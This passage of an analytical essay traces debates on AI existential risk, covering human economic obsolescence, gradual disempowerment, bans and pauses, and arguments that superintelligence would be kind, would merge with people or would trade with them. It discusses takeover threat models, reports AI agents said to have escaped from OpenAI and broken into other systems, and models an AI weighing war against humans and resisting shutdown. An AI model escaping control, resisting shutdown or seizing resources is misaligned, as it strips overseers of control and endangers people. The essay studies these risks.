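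A small invented economy shows how this could work. It has 1,000 hectares of land and 100 people, and each person needs the produce of one hectare to live. At first a hectare rents for $1,000 a year and a worker earns $20,000. Then robot firms arrive that can make $50,000 a year from a hectare by covering it with solar panels and machinery. They bid against one another until the rent is close to $50,000. A worker who still earns $20,000 can now afford only about 0.4 of a hectare, so he starves even though nobody has attacked him.

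An economist might correctly object that people would still have work because of comparative advantage. Even if robots are better at every job, their lead is larger at some jobs than others, and it is more profitable to leave people the jobs where it is smallest. But this doesn't settle how much those jobs will pay.

Suppose that a robot needs a tenth of a hectare to do a year's bookkeeping and 0.4 of a hectare to do a year's gardening, and that land is its only cost. No firm will pay a person more than the robot would cost, which is $5,000 for the bookkeeping and $20,000 for the gardening. The worker sensibly becomes a gardener, earns $20,000 and starves anyway. Higher or lower rents make no difference to this result, because they change the highest possible wage and the cost of living in the same proportion. He can live on his wages only if there is some job for which a robot would use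 at least as much land as he needs to stay alive. (Or customers might want a human for the job, perhaps as a priest or an actor, and then the price of a robot wouldn't limit his pay.)

Ownership makes much more difference. Someone who owns a hectare can live on it even when rents are high enough to ruin a tenant, and someone who owns two can rent out the second for $50,000 a year. So much depends on who owns land and machines when the robots arrive, and on whether their property rights last. In an appendix to his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argues that if property rights are nearly perfect, less productive groups keep what they have, although their share of the total shrinks. Without such rights, they could lose everything.

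Taxes could also save the tenants, as Moravec allowed. He thought governments could support people "in high style" on what robots produced, perhaps for a long while. In the example, a 10 per cent tax on all land rents raises $5 million a year, or $50,000 for each of the 100 people, which is enough to rent a hectare. The same rate works at any rent, because the revenue rises with the cost of living. The necessary tax rate is the share of the land that people need, and a rich robot economy could easily pay it.

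In economic terms, the extinction Moravec described looks fairly easy to prevent, but somebody has to be able and willing to collect the tax. Bostrom doubted that such a tax could last while societies competed, because a society that subsidised its less productive members would grow more slowly than one that didn't, and might eventually lose out to it. He thought the only secure solution might be a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

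### Gradual disempowerment

The modern version of these arguments is mostly about why the people in charge would stop being willing to look after everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any sudden leap in AI or plot by the machines. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. They think we underestimate the second reason because we have never seen a society that could run without people.

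In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and around 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a harmful ideology needs living people to spread it, which puts some limit on the harm it can do. If AI does the work, fights the wars and produces the culture, these needs weaken. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who are hoping for a share of that revenue.

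Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a dwindling share of economic decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs. One cause the paper suggests is the one Moravec described, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues don't think people would easily stop the process after noticing it. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals, and the winners could spend their profits on influencing politics and public opinion. They also think that having each AI system follow its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

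The weakest step in the argument is from "the state doesn't need your work" to "the state won't look after you". Retired people do no paid work, and in most democracies they do well because they vote. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments seem to be responsive partly because they depend on workers, but it is hard to know how responsive they would remain without that dependence.

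Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that the many feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all make things worse. He says they leave out backlash, organised opposition and open conflict, although people have often resisted technologies that threatened them. Public opinion in 2026 gives him some support. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, quotes an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. But protest works when somebody has to take notice of it, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will have most leverage while the economy still depends on them. An early backlash would therefore count for more than a late one.

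The evidence on jobs was still mixed in 2025. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. They could rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent.

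Both findings could be right, since employers may stop hiring beginners well before they cut anyone's pay. Neither comes close to showing that people are becoming superfluous, and both concern much weaker AI than that of late 2026. Rising wages wouldn't refute the theory either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse shortly before it can do all of them, which makes the theory hard to test early. Labour's share of national income is probably a better measure than the number of jobs, because a large and lasting fall in it would mean that people were losing the economic importance on which the argument depends.

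### Joy's remedy

Joy's own proposal comes less from these economic worries than from a fear of things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and large facilities, but he expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to put comparable destruction within reach of a small group that had only the knowledge. A single engineered germ or tiny machine could copy itself many times, and he thought molecular assemblers were likely within 20 years. Drexler had proposed a kind of nanotechnological immune system to defend the biosphere. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere instead, as a real immune system can attack the body.

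He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative. People would refrain from developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up its biological weapons. The country had reasoned that such weapons are very hard to invent but easy to copy, so its own research would end up arming its enemies. The treaties of 1972 on biological weapons and 1993 on chemical weapons followed.

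Joy admitted that it would be hard to verify that people had given up the technology. A nuclear test leaves radioactivity that other countries can measure, but a laboratory working on genetics or robotics may look the same whether or not its purpose is harmless. Most of the work is also commercial. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, online and in person, and expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists and engineers to take an oath and have the courage to blow the whistle.

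His precedent is less encouraging than he makes it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. The United States also gave up little by renouncing germ weapons, since it kept its nuclear weapons and germ weapons had no civilian market. By contrast, the abilities that might make AI dangerous are the same ones that make it valuable.

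The essay's remedy also doesn't fit the problem in its title. A treaty might stop people from building self-replicating weapons while leaving ordinary research alone. But people would become superfluous through useful products, such as cheaper bookkeeping and better medical advice, and there is no obvious line between the harmless products and the rest. To prevent that by relinquishment, governments would have to give up much of what people want from AI. Taxes and wider ownership are much better suited to the problem.

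### Why Yudkowsky opposed bans in 2001

*Creating Friendly AI* is scathing about Joy in its section on policy. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's repeated claim that "we" must relinquish these technologies, because humanity isn't a single agent that can decide things. If it were, he thought, it could more easily end world hunger or make every country a liberal democracy. He argued that even if the United States and most other nations banned AI, computers would go on getting cheaper, putting AI within reach of the countries that ignored the ban, then of small factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone who thought the world could abandon computing technology should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

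He also expected a failed attempt at a ban to do harm. It would drive research out of public view, stop academics from discussing how to make AI friendly, and leave the lead to people who cared less about safety. He suspected that supporters of a ban would never plan for this, because people recoil from any risk they can see. They might prefer a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk of extinction, with a 5 per cent chance of escaping altogether, to the certainty of facing a 20 per cent risk. The first option carries a total risk of 85.5 per cent, more than four times as high.

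Yudkowsky also thought that no law could be both checkable in court and sufficient to make an AI friendly. An official can check whether a program contains a required feature, but not whether its makers understood what they were doing. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code, which would mainly produce code that looked well organised. He expected Congress to choose rules that sounded absolute, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. He preferred to rely on the brightest researchers being in the lead and to help projects he approved of, since this would do some good even if few people joined in.

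Much of this depended on friendliness taking little extra work. Yudkowsky predicted that it would take less than a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI, so a careful project wouldn't fall far behind a careless one. But if computing power became so plentiful that people could produce AI by something like directed evolution, without understanding it, he thought friendliness would take most of the work and any project that skipped it would win. In that case, he wrote, humanity might come through all right with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

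### Which technology should come first

Bostrom agreed that some people would get around bans. If a technology has great commercial potential and doesn't need rare materials or huge factories, he thought preventing it was probably impossible, at least in a world of many independent powers. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere after a single breach.

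He therefore proposed what he called differential technological development: slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. In biology, governments would promote vaccines and sensors and try to delay weapons. If a country refused to join the controls on assemblers and all persuasion failed, he thought other states might have to attack it, even though it had attacked nobody.

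Both men concluded that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. A well-made superintelligence could design defences against nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose that each carries a 20 per cent risk of ending humanity, and that surviving superintelligence removes the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 36 per cent (20 per cent plus a fifth of the remaining 80).

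The calculation assumes that superintelligence will be just as dangerous whenever it arrives. Bostrom says that its dangers are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". That is true, but it doesn't show that the dangers will stay the same size. If the risk is 50 per cent now and some decades of research would cut it to 20, then waiting is better even if nanotechnology arrives in between, because the total risk from both would be 36 per cent. *Creating Friendly AI* gives a reason to expect the risk to grow with time instead, because more computing power would let less competent people build AI without making it any easier to build safely. *Differential technological development* tried to model the question using survey estimates of various risks, and found that faster AI could easily reduce the total risk of catastrophe. But it also found that the answer depends heavily on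 numbers that are very hard to estimate, and that other reasonable guesses would reverse it.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He refused to sign an open letter in which other researchers had just asked for a six-month pause, because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to agree to shut down the large computing clusters, track sales of advanced chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over time as better methods let people do more with less hardware. He also wrote that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. Bostrom had said something similar about assemblers in 2002.

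His main reason was that he no longer thought making a superintelligence friendly would take little extra work. He thought it might take thirty years or more to learn how to build one without killing everyone, and a project that spent thirty years on safety would certainly lose to one that didn't. The situation now is much like the bad case in his 2001 treatise, which warned about directed evolution, because modern training resembles directed evolution closely enough for the warning to apply.

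The hardware also turned out differently. The leading systems come from companies with enormous data centres full of specialised chips that only a few firms can make. Inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a hacker in a basement. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that international monitoring should begin at as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's first anniversary, describes AI agents that escaped onto the internet from inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were breaking into other companies' systems by July.

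None of this answers the objection he made to Joy. He has argued that a halt is necessary, but that does not show it is possible. "We" are no more united than in 2001, and a halt would have to hold for decades while the computing power required for any given ability kept falling. Concentrated chip production makes a ban easier to enforce in its early years than he expected, but it helps less as time passes.

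Some critics think that even a successful halt would be a mistake. The LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress has depended on a surge of investment that would be very hard to restart. The writer concludes that a pause would probably mean a long AI winter, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate risk of extinction. Yudkowsky, however, thinks extinction is close to certain, not a moderate risk. The writer also exaggerates how final a pause would be. By wolajacy's own account, hardware would keep improving without the investment, so progress would slow but not end.

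Others worry about who would benefit from a slowdown. When the heads of AI companies backed one in September 2026, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks was among those who argued that it would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also quotes him challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they only wanted rules that suited them.

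### Halts, pauses and pacing in late 2026

No government has halted the development of advanced AI, but the idea has moved from the fringe into ordinary politics. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that comes close to relinquishment. It would prohibit superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

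In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They want the ability to hold development back when safety requires it, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Carlsmith (2026) calls this ability "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

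Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, saying that the industry must pace itself. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay. In it, Amodei also proposed giving outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside the companies so that they can watch what goes on (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this.

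Berkowitz reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down in this way only by as much as they lead China, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. A nine-month lead, for example, would give them nine months to work on safety. That might be very useful if the remaining problems are ordinary engineering, but it would be almost worthless if Yudkowsky is right that they need decades. Amodei has also said he would be open to a verifiable pause that was "truly global", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), but he thinks one is unlikely. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to slow China down, which may make China less willing to cooperate.

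A single company could also stop and see whether others follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which the company suspends research on new capabilities, moves its staff to safety and product work, and starts again if its rivals carry on. This answers the most serious part of the objection that only careful companies will stop, because the pause doesn't have to be permanent. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and that companies rarely do so.

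In Congress, the AI bills were still in committee in December. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist quoted in Newsweek, says it is uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists to force the whole industry to slow down. The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and some of them, including Senator Elissa Slotkin, favour a pause. Representatives of both parties are forming a caucus on AI safety, though one of its founders, George Whitesides, says doing nothing and banning AI are not the only options.

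International agreement has not gone much beyond principles. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that wants much stricter controls, reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control. In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Days later, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about it, according to the Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by late November Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Neither government has explained how this will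 work, and the agreement does not limit how capable an AI either country may build.

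## The case that a greater mind would be kind, or that people would join it

The optimists of around 2000 thought that nobody would need protecting from a superintelligence, whether by careful design or by bans. Some hoped that a greater mind would be kinder or that people would join it, and some expected a machine in a human economy to gain more by trading with people than by fighting them.

### Yudkowsky before 2001

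Yudkowsky once firmly believed that a greater mind would be kinder. In November 1996, aged 17, he announced web pages that offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*). Two weeks later he explained why he thought superintelligences, which he called Powers, would be ethical (Yudkowsky 1996, *Re: Singularity-worship*).

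Yudkowsky started with a chain of subgoals. You cross the room for a tissue so that you can blow your nose and stop an itch. The chain ends at the itch, which evolution made unpleasant, and nothing justifies the goal of stopping it. He argued that a mind that questioned every goal would look for one that justified itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life, compared it to a First Cause, and expected it to be the same for all minds. He thought a superintelligence would find it and act on it. If human lives had objective meaning, the superintelligence would know. He wrote that if they didn't, he didn't care ethically "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

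This argument works only if a self-justifying goal exists, a superintelligence finds it, finding it changes what the superintelligence does, and the goal protects people. Yudkowsky soon noticed that he had no argument for the last condition. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he admits that when he promised ethical Powers he had no idea what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good might involve taking everyone apart.

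He still thought that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He expected a goal that somebody had simply programmed in to fade as the machine became more intelligent, and a goal with good reasons behind it to survive. He gave an 85 per cent chance that this was certain beyond some level of intelligence, at least for any seed AI humans could design. But he could not say what the surviving goal would be. He thought people's fate depended on whether superintelligences needed atoms for anything, whether they valued people, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and didn't value people, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and the arguments changed from month to month.

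This helps to explain Yudkowsky's most notorious line from those years, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He didn't want people to die, but if a superintelligence acts on the true morality, anyone who sides with humanity against it opposes what is right. He sounded very different by December 2001, when he was sick of hearing people describe the Singularity as a race that forces out slow runners (Yudkowsky, 2001, *One humanity, all in the same boat*).

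### Hall's virtuous machines

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, was hopeful for reasons that didn't require a Meaning of Life. His paper "Ethics for Machines", from about 2000, treats morality as a product of evolution. In his account, people inherit an instinct to learn the moral code around them, much as they learn a language, and codes that help a group flourish tend to spread. Drexler strongly recommended the paper, according to the Foresight Institute's notice *"Ethics for Machines" paper: Excellent*.

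In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his later book *Beyond AI*, Hall applied the idea to superintelligence. He argued that people had become better because they had become smarter, and that machines would go further because they would have none of our animal heritage. He thought people would have to work hard to earn the privilege of the machines' company.

Hall's most concrete reason, from a later talk also called *Ethics for Machines*, is that the further ahead an agent plans, the better off it is. Early chess programs looked only a few moves ahead, so one might take a pawn with its queen without noticing that the other side would then take the queen. Hall applies the same point to life among other intelligent agents. A cheat who looks only one move ahead sees the profit but misses that, twenty moves later, nobody will be willing to deal with him.

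This is a good reason for a machine to be honest, but it applies equally to the paperclip machine, which would keep its promises to people as long as their opinion of it mattered.

In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, the AI developer Peter Voss says that Hall confuses description with prescription. A moral code isn't right just because it has spread. Voss also says that Hall never clearly defines or justifies the standard he implicitly uses, "group dynamism". He criticises Hall for failing to see how much morality depends on high-level intelligence and consciousness, for denying that reason can produce a morality, and for condemning self-interest.

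The missing justification matters for human survival because a standard based on what makes a group thrive doesn't settle who belongs to the group. Superintelligences might form a thriving group of their own with no place for people. The best evidence for Hall's view is probably that over a few centuries people have outlawed slavery and extended rights to strangers, partly by reasoning about it. Evidence against it is that people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, far more than their less educated ancestors did.

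Showing that a superintelligence would understand morality is also not enough to show that it would be kind. Bostrom granted in 2003 that it could surpass people at moral thinking, but he still thought its designers would have to give it the right motives. A con man, for example, can understand his victims' feelings and still cheat them. (Philosophers disagree about whether a fully rational mind could understand a moral truth and remain unmoved by it. See "Would a superintelligence's goals leave room for people?") Even a morally superior machine might be uncomfortable to live with. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold want machines that aim for the moral high ground, but ask whether such machines would end up policing people's values.

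The argument still has defenders. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* (2025), a reply to an article from Yudkowsky's institute, presents a "Superwisdom Thesis", which holds that a machine that keeps improving itself necessarily becomes wise and does not pursue human extinction. Because the thesis claims necessity, a single possible design that improved itself without becoming wise would refute it. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, an optimistic response to the 2025 book, notes that Yudkowsky was once wildly enthusiastic himself.

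Many people who think the danger is exaggerated don't argue that a greater mind would be kind. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the case he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2025 that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct, which implies that he doesn't expect intelligence to produce kindness by itself.

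### Why Yudkowsky gave up the view

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008. One of them, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, traces the mistake to his parents, who told him when he questioned their religion that experience mattered more than intelligence. He concluded that people who belittled intelligence didn't understand it. When somebody later told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person, he took it as the same misunderstanding. He reasoned that his own moral code had taken a lot of thought and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee, so superintelligence would surely imply "supermorality".

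The actual argument he had by 1997 was cleverer than this. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs it from memory. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero, so the value of building a superintelligence comes to this:

value of building = P(meaning) × (gain if there is a meaning) + P(no meaning) × 0

The second term is always zero, so only the first can affect the decision. The argument held that humans had failed to find the meaning in 2,500 years of philosophy, so they should build something that could. Anyone who objected that it might wipe out humanity was saying either that wiping out humanity was right, or that nothing was right or wrong, in which case there was nothing wrong with building it.

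In 2008 Yudkowsky said he couldn't count the flaws in his 1997 argument. One is that the argument doesn't depend on the value being zero. If every outcome were worth 100, that case would cancel as well, because only differences between outcomes matter to a choice. A more serious flaw is that he had thought of "should" as a force that moves any mind that grasps it. He had therefore left out the possibility that wiping out humanity is wrong and the machine does it anyway. This possibility doesn't cancel, because its value is hugely negative, yet he had given it no probability.

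Yudkowsky gave up the view gradually. Friendly AI began as a contingency plan in case superintelligence didn't bring morality with it, according to LessWrong's *2008 Articles Summaries*, and having a fallback made it easier for him to doubt the original plan. He wrote *Creating Friendly AI* during this transition. He later advised readers to treat anything he had written up to 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name.

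In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates his full reversal to late 2002. He had started to think of intelligence as optimisation, a process that steers the world towards whatever ranks highest by its own standard. He disliked what he now thought his 1997 designs would have done.

He is nearly as hard on his 2001 self, who knew that a superintelligence might not be friendly but carried on at full speed. He had careful arguments for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake but never really felt that one could happen, much as a teenager who doesn't believe he is immortal may still not wear a seat belt. He had also been watching his rivals. He later thought that even the best project available could kill everyone, because being better than the others would not make it safe. He believed the only safe policy was to say "I'm not ready to write code" and wait until he knew it was safe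 to proceed.

In the comments, one reader, apparently Shane Legg, who helped found DeepMind two years later, objected that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving it to take longer than building the first powerful AI. Another reader asked how much Yudkowsky's "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. That's a fair question, since he was sure in 1996 that superintelligences would be ethical and is now nearly sure that they would kill everyone. But the flaw in the 1997 argument doesn't depend on whether his later views are right.

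### Merging with the machines

Ray Kurzweil was optimistic for a different reason. He expected people to merge with machines. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that in the 2030s tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect brains to computers, and that the non-biological part of people's thinking would keep growing. He set the Singularity for 2045, when the non-biological intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He thought this intelligence would reflect our values because it would be us.

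At a conference at Carnegie Mellon in October 2000, he said the robots would send messages to neurons to simulate sights, sounds, smells and even emotions, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000).

The strongest argument for merger is that it could be gradual. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a device that does exactly the same job. You are presumably still you. If the surgeon keeps replacing neurons one at a time, there is no obvious point at which you stop existing. Joy asked Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, about merging with robots. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy still thought it far more likely that a robotic existence would be unlike a human one in any sense we understand, and that our humanity might well be lost along the way.

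Hillis's remark doesn't really answer Joy, because people can get used to a change and still have lost something. The neuron example is better, but it shows less than Kurzweil needs, because the new parts are supposed to make people enormously more intelligent and so can't just do the same job as the old ones. At the Carnegie Mellon conference, David Gelernter also denied that a mind is like software, which can move from one computer to another. He said that Joe Schwartz's mind cannot run on Melissa Feinstein's brain. This objection applies more to copying a person into a computer than to implants that leave the brain in place.

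Like Joy, Yudkowsky thought in 1998 that the old self would probably not survive, but this didn't bother him much. He asked what would become of hope and fear in a mind that instantly knew the probability of every statement. He thought that once people lost their old fears, they would no longer be reluctant to rewrite themselves completely. He was impatient with "chocolateers", who expected their future selves to go on enjoying chocolate. The best possibility he could offer them was an archive in which earlier versions of a person kept running as a backup.

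But his argument depends partly on the idea that intelligence weakens goals that lack a justification, an idea he later dropped. Without it, a woman who loves her children and becomes a thousand times smarter has no obvious reason to remove that love. By Bostrom's reasoning about goals, she has a reason to protect it. Human motives are less tidy than the goals in that reasoning, so this doesn't guarantee that she would keep it, but it suggests Joy was too quick to assume that people would lose their humanity.

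Control is a bigger difficulty. On Kurzweil's figures, the biological part would eventually contribute a negligible fraction of the thinking. If the rest has goals of its own, those goals will determine what the combined mind does, even if we call the combination "us". The designers of such an implant would face the same control problem as the designers of a separate AI.

People would also have to merge with machines before superhuman AI arrived. Yudkowsky told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he didn't expect merger to produce the first superhuman minds. He compared it to putting a robotic exoskeleton on a horse. Engineers could barely begin to do that a century after the first cars, he said, and a real car would still be faster.

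So far the evidence favours him. In 2023 two research teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempted speech into text at about 60 to 80 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. These implants restore a lost ability but don't add a new one. Faster implants might not help much either. The Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in vastly more. If they are right, a person connected to a much faster machine would mostly slow it down.

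The argument that people would join a greater mind leaves open what happens to those who can't or won't. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes a disagreement among the Extropians, a mostly libertarian group who wanted technology to carry people beyond human limits. Max More, their founder, imagined an enhanced superman who would "exude benevolence". Moravec told an interviewer that people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that their fate was largely irrelevant. Goertzel, who knew several of the Extropians, thought this contradiction was both their core weakness and a source of their energy. Unless everyone joins, those left out have to hope More was right that enhanced people would be benevolent, a version of the argument that greater minds are kinder.

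Kurzweil kept both of his main dates, human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he still expected tiny robots to connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s. Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink partly so that people could keep up with AI.

### Trade and cooperation

The argument from trade is that a machine would have reason to trade with people rather than fight them, even if it weren't kind and nobody had an implant. Fighting uses up resources, while comparative advantage means that even a far more productive machine can gain from trade. An AI that develops in a human economy also depends on people for chips, electricity and contracts.

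The economist Robin Hanson has developed the most careful version. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he expected AI to improve across a whole economy of developers who traded with and borrowed from one another, so that no single system would leave the rest far behind. In a blog post the following year, he argued that people should care less about the values of future robots and more about sharing a system of law with them. If you had to move abroad, he argued, you would look for a country where you could prosper and where the law restrained people who might rob you, rather than choose one by its answers to a survey on values. Robots would need such laws to deal with one another, he reasoned, and robbing humans might undermine those laws.

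Yudkowsky had already given the main reply in *Creating Friendly AI*, where even the cheesecake-builder cooperates only until it is much stronger than people. A model that the political scientist James Fearon used in 1995 to explain wars makes this more precise. Suppose people and a machine are in dispute over 100 units of resources. The machine would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost it c. It can therefore expect 100p − c from fighting. If t is what it gains from having people alive to trade with, it will accept a deal only if people keep no more than this:

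100(1 − p) + c + t

Leave out trade for a moment. If the machine has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a war would cost it 10, people can keep up to 50. If the chance rises to 99 per cent and the cost falls to 0.1, they can keep at most 1.1. The optimist has to show that at least one of the three terms stays large enough to live on. In the scenario that worried Yudkowsky, the machine has its own nanotechnology and all three are close to zero. (Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a large t, for the same reason that it didn't save the workers in Moravec's market.)

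A share of 1.1 per cent might still be a fortune if the machine had settled the solar system. But the deal also has to last. A machine that accepts half this year will want 98.9 per cent next year if it has become much stronger, and people who expect this have a reason to attack first. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know they would be better off with a settlement.

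Law is one possible answer. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that governments should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. At present, an AI with its own goals has little to lose by resisting people, because they can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. With these rights, it could expect to profit from many small trades, all of which a war would put at risk. This could work well while people are strong enough to enforce contracts. After that, it would depend on Hanson's claim that the AIs would still need the law for their own purposes and couldn't easily exclude people from it. The European empires are a discouraging precedent, since they protected property at home while taking land from people abroad.

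Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has also argued for giving AIs legal freedoms so that they have less reason to fight. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to critics who say their work will destroy the world, and treat the Yudkowsky and Soares book as the closest thing to a standard statement of the critics' case. Softmax, a company co-founded by the technology executive Emmett Shear, hopes that AIs trained in groups will learn to care about the others in their group, which is closer to Hall's view than to Hanson's.

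Even if people had nothing to trade, they might survive because keeping them alive would take so few resources. In 1998 Yudkowsky imagined a "Mortal/Singularity Compact", in which every superintelligence gives a quintillionth of its capacity to the species that made it. One species in a quintillion might be able to check how earlier superintelligences had behaved before deciding whether to build its own, so superintelligences in general would benefit from a good reputation. He thought the idea improbable. The share would also be too small to keep everyone alive if the superintelligence had only the Sun's output. A quintillionth of that is about 400 megawatts, or a twentieth of a watt for each person now alive, and a human body needs about 100 watts. The superintelligence would need the output of thousands of suns, or people would have to live as very efficient simulations.

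A machine that cared about people even slightly could easily do better than this. Yudkowsky later answered, in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is the same problem as getting it to care completely. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagrees. He thinks that minds with many messy preferences, like people's, could quite easily end up with a little concern for weaker creatures that already exist, and that a little might be enough when sparing them takes almost no resources. A pessimist might reply that this is not safe to rely on, because the form the concern takes also matters. People are fond of dogs, for example, but have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

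## The case that the danger was remote or idle speculation

Unlike the people discussed so far, many computer scientists in 2001 did not think superintelligence was worth arguing about. One researcher, whom McCullagh did not name, called Yudkowsky's project worthless speculation and added, "Call me when you have running code."

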